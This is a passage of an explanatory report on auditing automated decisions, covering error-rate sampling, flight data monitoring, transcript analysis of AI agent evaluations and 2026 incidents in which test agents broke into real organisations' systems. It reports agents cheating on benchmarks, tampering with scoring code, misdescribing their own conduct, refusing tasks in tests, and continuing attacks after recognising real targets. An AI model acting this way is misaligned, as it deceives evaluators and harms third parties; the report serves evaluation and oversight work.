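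The least certain number in the formula is s. The authority can estimate it by mixing records with known errors into the sample and counting how many the reviewers find. The same test works if the reviewer is a language model. But the estimate applies only to errors like the planted ones. If the reviewers misread the statute the same way the programmers did, s is zero for the misplaced cap, and they won't find that error however large the sample is.

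The authority would do better to have two people review different records than to have both review every record. If each independently recognises 60% of errors, together they recognise 84%, which reduces the sample from 998 records to 712 but raises the number of reviews from 998 to 1,424. The combined rate is probably lower than 84%, since two caseworkers with the same training are likely to miss the same errors, much like Knight and Leveson's students.

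Reviewers also flag some correct payments as errors. If they do this for 1% of correct payments, a sample of 600 will produce about six false alarms and three real errors, and somebody has to check all nine again. APHIS recommends a similar second step for tests during outbreaks, but warns that ruling out nearly all false positives also means missing more real infections.

### A sample with no errors

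If the caseworkers review 600 records and find nothing wrong, the authority still can't conclude that its system makes no errors. Surgeons faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when some reported series of keyhole operations without complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded them that if an event has not happened in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n, as long as n is above 30.

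The number three comes from the formula for P. With s = 1, a sample without errors has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

For 600 clean records, the limit is 3/600, or 0.5%. In a system that makes 100,000 decisions a month, that allows for up to 500 wrong decisions, the same number the misplaced cap causes. If reviewers recognise only 60% of errors, the limit rises to 3/(600 × 0.6), or about 0.8%.

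A clean sample proves even less about small groups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups such as patients of a certain age. A random sample of 600 benefits records contains about 30 households with three or more children. Even if all 30 payments are right, the error rate among all such households could be as high as 10%. A report on a clean sample should therefore state how many records it includes from each group that matters.

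### Comparing decisions with what happened later

A reviewer can compare a benefit payment with the statute because the statute determines the amount. Many systems make predictions or rankings for which no rule determines the correct result. To check them, an organisation has to link the record of each decision to a record of what later happened to the person. If the system works as its makers intended, people who received the same score should, on average, have had the same need.

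Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) made such a comparison in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health*. They studied a commercial risk score that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. According to *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study, the software covered 70 million patients a year.

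The score accurately predicted how much a patient's care would cost, but less money was spent on Black patients because they had unequal access to care. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one can easily see a doctor and has bills of $8,000, while the other often goes without treatment and has bills of $5,000. A score that predicts both bills perfectly will still rank the second patient as less in need of help.

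Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of patients with the same risk score, using the number of active chronic conditions and signs of uncontrolled illness. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The researchers estimated that correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

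The software had learned to predict costs, as its objective required, but the health systems wanted to find patients who needed care. An engineer would have found no malfunction, and comparing the scores with later costs would have confirmed that the software worked well. The researchers could see this mismatch only by using a measure of health that did not depend on spending, and they also needed to know each patient's race to see whom it affected. An organisation that links decisions to outcomes therefore has to choose an outcome that represents what it wants, which may be harder to obtain than the one the system already predicts.

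Outcomes also depend on things other than the system's decisions. Arkansas could have compared hospital admissions among people who lost hours of home care with admissions among those who did not. But if the algorithm worked even roughly as intended, the people who lost hours were healthier to begin with, and they might have had fewer admissions even if the cuts harmed them. A fair comparison would compare people with similar assessments but different hours.

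The method is slow because it can reveal an error only after the outcome has occurred, and some outcomes are never observed. It would also do little to reveal household B's overpayment. An extra €90 does not make a family ill or put it into debt, so the authority has no outcome to link to the payment.

### Routine review of flight data

An authority could use any of these comparisons only after someone becomes suspicious. Airlines, by contrast, check the records of ordinary flights. The entry *Flight Data Monitoring (FDM)* in SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety, describes a process that routinely captures and analyses flight recorder data to make flying safer. North American airlines call it flight operations quality assurance, or FOQA. It became an international standard for operators of some commercial transport aircraft on 1 January 2005, with the condition that it be non-punitive,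 as Flight Safety Digest's *Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004) announced.

The input is the recording of every flight, with values such as speed, flap position and vertical acceleration. The airline has to define the events it is looking for before anyone can search the recordings. For example, it might define a hard landing as one where the vertical acceleration at touchdown exceeds a certain value. Software then lists each *exceedance*, a case where a value crosses its threshold.

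The aircraft maker Airbus advises airlines to keep event definitions simple and meaningful to pilots, and to check their thresholds with simulators, comparisons between data sources or actual flights. The recorder also has to measure often enough, because one that stored vertical acceleration only once every few seconds could miss the moment of touchdown. Analysts then go through the results by hand, reject flights with inconsistent data and look for large deviations.

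A single exceedance may just have been caused by a gust of wind, so analysts also look for patterns. EASA's *Flight data monitoring, analysis techniques and principles* (2021), guidance from the European aviation safety agency, treats the number of events and the event rate as separate measures. Suppose an airline records 20 hard landings out of 10,000 at one airport and ten out of 2,000 at another. The second airport has fewer hard landings but deserves attention because its rate is higher, at five per thousand compared with two.

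The recording shows what the aircraft did but not always why, so an airline or flight department may appoint a *gatekeeper*, who sometimes interviews the crew about what the recorder did not capture. *How to Start a Flight Data Monitoring (FDM) Program*, a guide from the American business aviation association NBAA, insists that this person should not be a manager who can dismiss or discipline staff. Pilots are more likely to explain a mistake to a colleague who can't fire them. A benefits authority would have the same reason to keep its reviewers separate from the managers who assess caseworkers.

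NBAA's *Case Studies of Flight Data Monitoring (FDM) Programs* describes how monitoring hard landings and flights that exceeded flap limits saved money on maintenance. In another case, the operator Flexjet used flight data and other information to work out how frozen brakes had led to emergency braking and serious tyre damage. Flexjet investigated after the event, so this case shows the value of having the data more than the value of reviewing it routinely.

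The evidence that routine review prevents accidents is suggestive but weak. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Air Safety and the Coefficient of Fiction* (2000) quotes Chris Hart of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as saying that airlines with review programmes had an accident rate about six times lower than those without. An insurer's comparison on the website The Airline Pilots found that non-American airlines with more than 14 years of flight data analysis had less than half the accident rate of American carriers. Airlines with 7 to 14 years of analysis also had a lower rate, but by a smaller margin.

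Neither comparison was controlled. An airline that can afford to analyse every flight probably also has newer aircraft and better training, and those alone could account for much of the difference. The larger benefit after more years of use is consistent with the programmes working, but it would also appear if the safest airlines had adopted them first. The case that flight data monitoring finds deviations is much stronger than the case that it reduces accidents by any particular amount.

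For the benefits authority, an equivalent programme would be a monthly list of payments that exceed the legal cap after subtracting arrears, with the rate for each type of household. The first list would contain 500 large families and no small ones, and an analyst could read the steps in a few of their entries. The threshold has to come from the statute. Aviation Today notes that airlines also use their recordings to establish what is normal, but that would be a poor standard for detecting an error that has been in the program since its launch.

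## What reading AI agents' transcripts has revealed

An airline can search its flight recordings for hard landings automatically because each one produces a reading above a threshold. AI agents' transcripts are harder to search this way because they are mostly text and testers often don't know in advance what to look for. When testers started reading transcripts closely, they found that many of the errors were in their own tests.

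### What a pass mark leaves out

An *agent benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with automatic marking. For each task, software sets up an environment, such as a copy of a buggy program, and gives the agent instructions and tools. The agent works until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. A *grader*, often another program, marks the result as a pass or a fail, and the agent's score is the share of tasks it passes.

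SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve Python projects, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. The agent gets a description of the bug and the project's code from before the fix. The grader then runs tests on the code the agent submits.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that the tests used to grade an agent's bug fix may not capture what the evaluator wants. The evaluator wants the bug fixed, but the grader only checks whether the code passes the tests, and an agent can sometimes pass them without fixing the bug. This is an error in the evaluation's written specification, which includes the task's wording, the environment, the scaffold and the grader. A mistake in any of these can make the score wrong.

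The score can be too high if an agent without the skill passes by finding the answer online, or too low if an agent that did everything right fails because the answer key is wrong.

### Faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline

τ-Bench Airline tests whether an agent can work in an airline's customer service. A language model plays the customer. The agent talks to it, looks up bookings in a database and changes them, and has to follow a written policy on matters such as refunds and cancellations. An answer key lists the actions the agent should have taken.

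Kirgis and colleagues examined the results of 13 models on the benchmark's 50 tasks. They scored each agent by the share of tasks it solved in all five attempts. An agent with an 80% chance of solving each task on any one attempt would score only about 33% if its attempts were independent (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

The researchers began with tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time and tasks that the more capable agents failed relatively often. Failures by better agents can point to a mistaken answer key, because these agents may follow the policy more closely and so depart from the key more often. Two language models then read the transcripts, and the researchers checked all 50 tasks by hand, finding faults in 25.

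| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key conflicts with the policy | 9 | The key expects a cancellation that the policy forbids |
| The instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The customer's instructions do not specify which booking to cancel |
| The database or the grading is wrong | 8 | A date of birth in the key differs from the one the agent can look up |

Removing the 25 faulty tasks from the 50-task benchmark raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%. The average agent passed 10.4 of the original 50 tasks and 10 of the 25 sound ones, so it passed only 0.4 of the faulty ones. Even a perfect agent might not have scored much above 50% on the original benchmark.

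Removing tasks that agents fail always raises the average, so the increase would be misleading if some of those tasks were merely hard. A team at Amazon separately checked the same benchmark by hand and found 24 faulty tasks, 20 of them also on Kirgis and colleagues' list. Removing only those 20 would still raise the average to between 33% and 35%. The exact size of the correction is debatable, but the original score was clearly much too low.

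The transcripts also revealed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the customer presses the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly the same score, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. An airline that chose between them by score alone would not know that GPT-4 Turbo was much more likely to give improper refunds.

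### Test questions in the scaffold

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, including τ-Bench Airline, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. The scaffold for the τ-Bench runs came from the benchmark's official repository and showed the model a few worked examples before each task. After the runs were complete, log analysis revealed that some of these examples came from the benchmark itself.

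The team excluded the scaffold's results. They could not have identified the problem from the scores alone, because an agent that has seen part of the test can score the same as a good agent. Someone with a record of the prompt can find the overlap by comparing it with the benchmark's tasks.

Kapoor and colleagues also analysed 1,634 transcripts from three other benchmarks and found reasons why scores might be too low. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Some of these agents would probably have failed anyway, so the obstacles probably caused a smaller share of the failures.

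Another fault came from two reasonable instructions that conflicted. One benchmark told agents to return a blank answer if they could not find the information. The scaffold told them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful in a separate field. Some models put their explanation for not answering into the answer itself, which lowered their accuracy. Neither the benchmark's designers nor the scaffold's could have seen this conflict by reading only their own instructions.

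Such faults are common enough to affect published results. Kirgis and colleagues cite one benchmark that underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% because of a scoring bug, and another that underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17% because it was too strict about numerical answers. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined 6,390 transcripts of its own safety tests. Some agents had refused to do the task, and others had trouble with their tools. A safety test that counts refusals as failures can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

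### Passing without doing the task

Agents can also pass a test without doing what it was meant to measure. CAISI built a tool that uses language models to search transcripts for such cases, and ran it on stored transcripts from earlier evaluations. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators implemented it, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. This definition does not require the model to intend to deceive anyone.

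| Benchmark | How agents passed | Share of runs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfied the tests without fixing the bug | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, on exploiting known security flaws | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

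People confirmed every successful case, so false alarms should be rare. The true shares may be higher, because the tool can miss cases.

These averages don't show that the cases cluster in particular tasks. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks, and several of them had loopholes that more than one model used. When different models pass the same task in the same unintended way, the task is probably at fault, and its designer can fix it.

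Failed attempts were much more common. On Cybench, every model tried at least once to guess the answer without solving the puzzle, and some did so in most of their runs. None of the guesses succeeded, so they did not inflate the scores.

SWE-bench Verified had a more basic flaw. Its tasks ask agents to fix bugs in real projects, and the projects' programmers fixed those bugs long ago. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2025 report to the benchmark's maintainers that agents could find later versions of the code in the project's history, which was still in the test environment. CAISI looked for this in its own transcripts and found that Claude Opus 4 had viewed later changes in some runs, but never the solution to its task.

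The same flaw appeared in SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of this type. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI model developer Poolside, explains that the later history stays in the environment unless someone deliberately removes it. Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, built a stricter environment that removes the history and blocks most internet access. It reran SWE-bench Pro and another benchmark there and describes a growing gap between the resulting scores and the standard ones. Cursor is not neutral, since it prefers its own benchmark to public ones, but anyone with access to the models could repeat the comparison.

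METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, describes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) how models from several developers exploited bugs in the scoring code or tampered with the task setup, which it calls *reward hacking*. When METR asked them, the models showed that they knew their behaviour was not what the user wanted, so they did not seem to have misunderstood the task.

Clearer instructions may therefore not be enough. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports a reward hacking rate of 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only those methods the task's designer probably intended. The increase could be chance if there were few runs, but the instruction did not stop the behaviour.

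The most recent figures come from an analysis of five models in UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, which the institute published in July 2026. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that rates of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. These rates include failed attempts, so they are not comparable with CAISI's shares of successful cheating.

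UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a task that was impossible because of a configuration mistake. The agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own test systems, which set off a security alert. If the agent had simply given up, it would have received an ordinary fail, and the institute's mistake would have been counted as the model's lack of skill.

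Asking the models about their behaviour was not reliable either. Less than half the time, they described their cheating as wrong, and their reasoning traces often did not mention it. An evaluator therefore has to examine an agent's actions as well as its account of them.

### From a question to a rubric

Someone who opens a thousand transcripts and asks whether the agent cheated will get only loose impressions. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more orderly procedure, in which analysts define a purpose, organise the logs, explore them, narrow the question, build a *scanner* (an automatic method for finding patterns in logs), validate it and use the results. Kirgis and colleagues offer four principles that overlap with much of this procedure.

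According to Kirgis and colleagues, evaluators may read transcripts to check whether a score reflects ability, whether that ability carries over to real use, or whether the agent did anything dangerous. The purpose determines how much proof they need. If an evaluator wants to know whether an agent ever deleted a database, one confirmed case is enough, so the search should miss as little as possible, even if it produces false alarms. To find out how common a behaviour is, the evaluator has to keep both missed cases and false alarms low.

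Dubois and colleagues work through an example in which agents did unexpectedly badly on Cybench. At first the researchers asked only whether they could trust the result.

The evaluator checks that the log is complete, removing unfinished runs and making sure the remaining transcripts contain the information needed to answer the question. To decide whether an agent broke a rule, a reader needs all the instructions the agent received. If the log is missing a line that allowed internet searches, the reader might count a permitted search as cheating.

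Dubois and colleagues warn that people are often tempted to skip reading a sample of transcripts. They recommend reading transcripts of different lengths, from both successes and failures. Successes that took suspiciously few steps deserve a closer look, as do easy tasks that an agent failed even though it solved harder ones.

In the Cybench example, the researchers found that some agents had refused important steps as "too dangerous", while others had stopped halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few of these cases but missed refusals that were worded differently. The researchers then asked how often agents refused.

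**Write a rubric.** A *rubric* is a written procedure for deciding whether a transcript shows a certain behaviour. The one for refusals had four categories:

- no refusal
- a partial refusal, after which the agent still made real progress
- an indirect refusal, where the agent avoided the task without declining it
- a persistent refusal, where the agent never attempted the task

Under Kirgis and colleagues' rubric for τ-Bench, the reader of a failed run first checks whether the agent obeyed the airline's policy and reasonably did what the customer asked. If it did both, the reader looks for a conflict between the answer key and the policy or database, or for an instruction with more than one reasonable interpretation.

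If a language model applies the rubric, Dubois and colleagues advise having it explain its reasoning before giving a verdict and cite the relevant passage. Models sometimes report things that are not in the transcript. In the Cybench example, some continued the hacking task instead of judging the transcript.

To validate a model's verdicts on transcripts, people label a sample themselves, ideally without seeing the verdicts, and compare the results. The sample has to include transcripts that the model did not flag, or nobody will notice what it missed. Kirgis and colleagues recommend using transcripts that were not used to improve the rubric.

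On 400 samples, the refusal scanner chose the same one of the four categories as the researcher 99.0% of the time. The review nevertheless revealed agents that gave up and claimed the task was impossible, so the researchers widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include them. High agreement shows that a scanner applies its rubric as a person would, but the rubric itself may contain a specification error, such as leaving out cases that matter. The researchers then checked the revised scanner against the same validation set, although a fresh set would have been a stricter test.

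The evaluator compares how common a labelled behaviour is in passing and failing runs. If agents guess answers only in runs that fail, as they did on Cybench, the guessing does not inflate the score. If refusals are much more common in failing runs, the score may underestimate what the model can do, and the evaluator can rerun those tasks to check.

A behaviour can correlate with an outcome without causing it. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that checked their own results were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Checking may help, but an agent with a result to check has already got further than one that is stuck. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one.

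### How reliable is a model as a reader?

Suppose evaluators have 1,000 transcripts, 50 of which contain a shortcut. A language model reads them all and flags 60.

| | Shortcut | No shortcut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged transcripts that contain a shortcut, here 40/60, or 67%. *Recall* is the share of all shortcuts that the model flags, here 40/50, or 80%. Recall has the same role in the sampling formula as the caseworkers' chance of recognising an error.

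Evaluators who check only the 60 flagged transcripts learn what share of the flags are correct (precision) but not what share of the shortcuts were flagged (recall). Kapoor and colleagues tested their tool this way. An evaluator would have to read about 240 of the 940 unflagged transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the ten missed shortcuts.

If the evaluators know both figures, they can correct the model's count. It flagged 6% of the transcripts, and the true share is:

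6% × 0.67 / 0.80 ≈ 5%

Precision also depends on how common the behaviour is. If only five of the 1,000 transcripts contained a shortcut, an equally good reader would find four of them and wrongly flag about 21 others, which would reduce its precision to 16%.

Kirgis and colleagues measured these values for the two models that looked for faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline. They used their own list of 25 such tasks as the standard and also compared that list with Amazon's.

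| Reader | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |
| Amazon's team | 24 | 83% | 80% |

The models missed very few faulty tasks but raised many false alarms. GPT-5 flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks, and its precision was as high as 66% only because half of the tasks were faulty. At the same rates, in a benchmark of 1,000 tasks with 50 faulty ones, it would find 46 of the faulty tasks and wrongly flag 456 sound ones, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct.

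The refusal scanner did much better, probably because a refusal is usually easier to recognise than an unfair answer key. Dubois and colleagues also note that model readers detect explicit signs better than subtle ones. Evaluators therefore have to measure a reader's reliability separately for each behaviour, and again whenever they change the model.

### Would better benchmarks be enough?

Most of these faults are mistakes in benchmarks. Kirgis and colleagues accept that better benchmarks could in theory remove the need to read transcripts, but they argue that as tasks become longer and more open-ended, even careful designers cannot foresee every shortcut.

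METR's experience supports them. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reports that METR had tried its tasks on people and AI agents beforehand to make the tasks clear and hard to cheat on, and models still found ways to cheat. The return of the history flaw in SWE-bench Pro is weaker support, because that benchmark's designers could have learned from the earlier one.

The reply is less convincing for τ-Bench Airline, because a careful editor could have found many of its faults by comparing the answer key with the policy and the database before any agent ran. Strict environments like Cursor's can also rule out a whole class of shortcuts, including ones nobody has seen yet.

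Designers often learn from transcripts what to repair. CVE-Bench's developers, for example, closed several loopholes that models could use to cheat. Better design could eventually make reading transcripts mostly unnecessary for a short task with a single correct answer. But long tasks in which an agent can write programs and use the internet have too many possible routes to check beforehand.

### Does it matter how an agent succeeds?

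Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. An agent that passes by copying a finished fix from a newer version of a library could not do the same for a bug that nobody has fixed before. They are responding to the argument that an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded, just as a programmer who found and used such a fix would have done their employer a favour.

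Poor work can also pass automatic tests. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *UTBoost* that code can pass SWE-bench without solving the problem, because the tests are often too weak. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed AI agents' solutions that had passed the automatic grader. According to a summary by Kirgis and colleagues, nearly half were not good enough to merge. The maintainers' objections were often about readability or the project's standards.

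This is good evidence against relying on the pass mark but weaker evidence for reading transcripts. The maintainers judged the finished code, which is also an outcome, so one response could be to ask for a better grader of outcomes. Kapoor and colleagues found in their transcripts that an agent had paid for a flight with the wrong credit card, but that mistake could also be found by checking the final booking.

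Transcripts can reveal errors that leave no trace in the final result. If an agent reads a customer's private file while making a correct booking, inspecting the booking will not reveal this. The same is true of an agent that looks for a leaked solution, fails to find it and then solves the task honestly. Its result is fine, but it might find a leaked solution on a later task.

### Errors in the reader

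The last objection is that evaluators who can't trust one language model to do a task may not be able to trust another to read its transcript and judge the work. A third model used to check the judge might need checking too, and so on indefinitely. Reading long transcripts also costs money that evaluators could spend on more tests.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for a specific behaviour in a text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. They claim that log analysis provides information that scores cannot, at a reasonable price, though they do not claim it is perfect.

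Having a language model read agents' logs is probably affordable. The logs of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard contain 2.5 billion tokens. At the price that Kapoor and colleagues give for GPT-5, $1.25 per million input tokens, reading them all once would cost about $3,100, plus the cost of generating the written verdicts. The runs cost $40,000. Reading all the logs several times to improve a rubric would multiply the reading cost, but evaluators can test the rubric on a small sample first.

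The reply only partly addresses errors. CAISI (2025) has three models read each transcript and averages their confidence, which should remove some random mistakes. But different models can make the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson's students did. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both flagged 29 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, and at least six of those were sound by the researchers' own count. Dubois and colleagues also warn that models may favour longer answers and texts written by similar models.

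Checking a judge against human labels avoids the need for another judge to check it, but people disagree as well. The lists from Kirgis and colleagues and the Amazon team agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the first list on 40 tasks and with the second on 41, so it differed from each team about as often as they differed from each other. Some of its supposed errors may therefore be on tasks where reasonable people disagree.

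Models that read transcripts are most useful when a person can check each result against something outside the transcript. If a model flags an answer key as breaking the airline's policy, an evaluator can look up the rule in a few minutes, so a false alarm wastes little time. A published rate of cheating based on a model's reading is harder to defend unless the evaluators also report the model's precision and recall in detecting cheating.

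## Records that existed but were not read

People can find an error in a record only if they read it. On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its trading software. Its staff had been receiving automatic emails about the fault since 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before trading began.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, explains what went wrong at Knight. The firm had written new code for its order router, the program that sends customers' orders to the stock exchanges. A technician copied the code to seven servers but missed the eighth, which still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The setting that turned on the new code on seven servers turned on Power Peg on the eighth. Because of a change made in 2005, Power Peg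 no longer stopped when it had filled an order, and in about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into four million trades.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier, and anyone who knew this would have had reason to ask why the emails mentioned it.

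Once trading began, senior staff looked at a record that showed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their screen did not display the limit or raise automatic alerts. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. Such a comparison would have shown millions of orders leaving when only 212 had entered.

An error goes through four stages before the affected people hear of it. *Recording* means storing what happened. *Searching* means going through the stored record, whether a person or a program does it, and *recognising* means understanding what the record contains. *Notifying* means telling the people affected. At Knight, recording took seconds, but nobody searched the record. In 2026 several organisations had to work through all four stages after learning that AI agents in their own tests had got into,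 or tried to get into, other people's systems.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests how good they are at hacking before it releases them. In one test, a capture-the-flag exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to find a piece of secret information on another machine in a closed network. Anthropic told the model in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments.

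Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching its own transcripts and stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. By 24 July Anthropic had identified three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. It notified Irregular on 27 July, along with the two of the three organisations it could reach, neither of which had noticed anything.

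The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic had the same transcripts in May as in July, but in May it had no particular reason to check them for internet access. The transcripts had been stored for at least 12 weeks when Anthropic searched them, which took two days.

The review covered 141,006 runs, and the three incidents occurred in six of them, or one run in 23,500. A random sample of the kind that suits a benefits authority would have been almost useless here. Even a reader who recognised every incident would have had only about a 2.5% chance of finding one in a sample of 600 runs. For a 95% chance, the sample would have to include a share f of all the runs, where:

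1 − (1 − f)⁶ = 0.95

This gives f ≈ 39%, or about 55,000 runs. For events this rare, searching every run for one specific sign makes more sense.

The sign was easy to define, because the prompt and the network contradicted each other. An automatic monitor could have checked one property:

if the prompt for run r rules out internet access, then outside connections(r) = 0

This check requires a copy of the prompt and a network log, but no judgement about what the model was trying to do. It could also have run live. Anthropic says the runs involved lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an alert at the first outside connection would have left plenty of time to stop them. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have tested the internet paths beforehand, monitored the logs in real time or reviewed the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly.

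### The set-up and the agents' conduct

The settings left the connection open, which was a specification error because Anthropic intended a sealed environment. The prompts also failed to list which systems belonged to the exercise. Anthropic thinks a clear list would probably have kept the models off the internet.

Once online, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and carried on, while an internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. The set-up error was the same in both cases, so it cannot by itself explain the difference. The research model may have stopped by chance, because when Anthropic later restarted it from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, but revised that judgement in September after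 studying the models' stated reasons more closely.

Whether the set-up or the agent is to blame matters for repairs. In Anthropic's view, closing the connection would have prevented all of these incidents, but it would not change how the models behave the next time someone leaves a connection open. The distinction matters less when searching the log, because a connection to an outside address appears there in either case.

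### What the first search missed

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, added a fourth incident. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic did not find it until August, more than six months later. If the company had deleted its transcripts after six months, the minimum retention period in the EU's AI Act, the record of this incident would have been gone by then.

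The July review was fast because Anthropic had an AI agent search for the relevant transcripts. The agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while compiling transcripts for METR, which was going to investigate the incidents independently. Nobody read the January transcript in the July review because the search had not returned it. The figure of 141,006 runs counts only those in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, and the company had already been wrong about which runs those were.

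The next search therefore started from many more transcripts, about 481 million. The collection included training environments, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and the logs of subagents, which carry out part of another agent's task. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

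| Stage | Transcripts | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | about 481 million | none |
| After the first scan | 9.2 million | Claude |
| Incidents of this severity | 4, in seven runs | Anthropic's staff |

Reading the 9.2 million flagged transcripts at one minute each would have taken one person about 153,000 hours, or roughly 85 years of full-time work. A minute is also far too short for a transcript like the Claude Mythos 5 one, which contains almost 1,900 actions.

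In a two-stage search, the second stage cannot recover a transcript that the first scan dropped, so the recall of the whole search is the product of the two stages' recalls. A scan that keeps 95% of the relevant transcripts, followed by a model that identifies 90% of those, finds about 86%. Anthropic's search found all four incidents that were already known, which is a good sign, but four is a small sample. Even a search that finds only 47% of incidents would find all four about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The known incidents were probably also easier to find than unknown ones, because the scan's designers knew what they looked like.

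So far the count of four rests on Anthropic's own search, and it would be stronger if outsiders confirmed it. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, for an initial eight weeks. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported that in October Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees have. METR has also had to search its own records, and said at the end of August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026).

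### OpenAI and the Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI found one of its incidents within two months but took another month to report it. The dates appear in almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November 2026. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, compiled a timeline from these documents.

In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent was working on a question about medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then retrieved both public and non-public files from a portal with statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal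 information.

By 12 August OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally, after a retrospective review spanning "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the event, or 84 counting from the American date of the event to the Australian date of the email. At least 29 of those days passed after OpenAI had found the incident.

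The email itself then went unread for almost 36 hours. OpenAI had sent it at 2.42 in the morning to an inbox for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff first saw it during a daily sweep. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company's response had not been good enough and that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A company might understandably want to check its facts before telling a government that it has been hacked, but Services Australia could not close the weakness without knowing about it, and until 15 September anyone else who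 found it could have used it.

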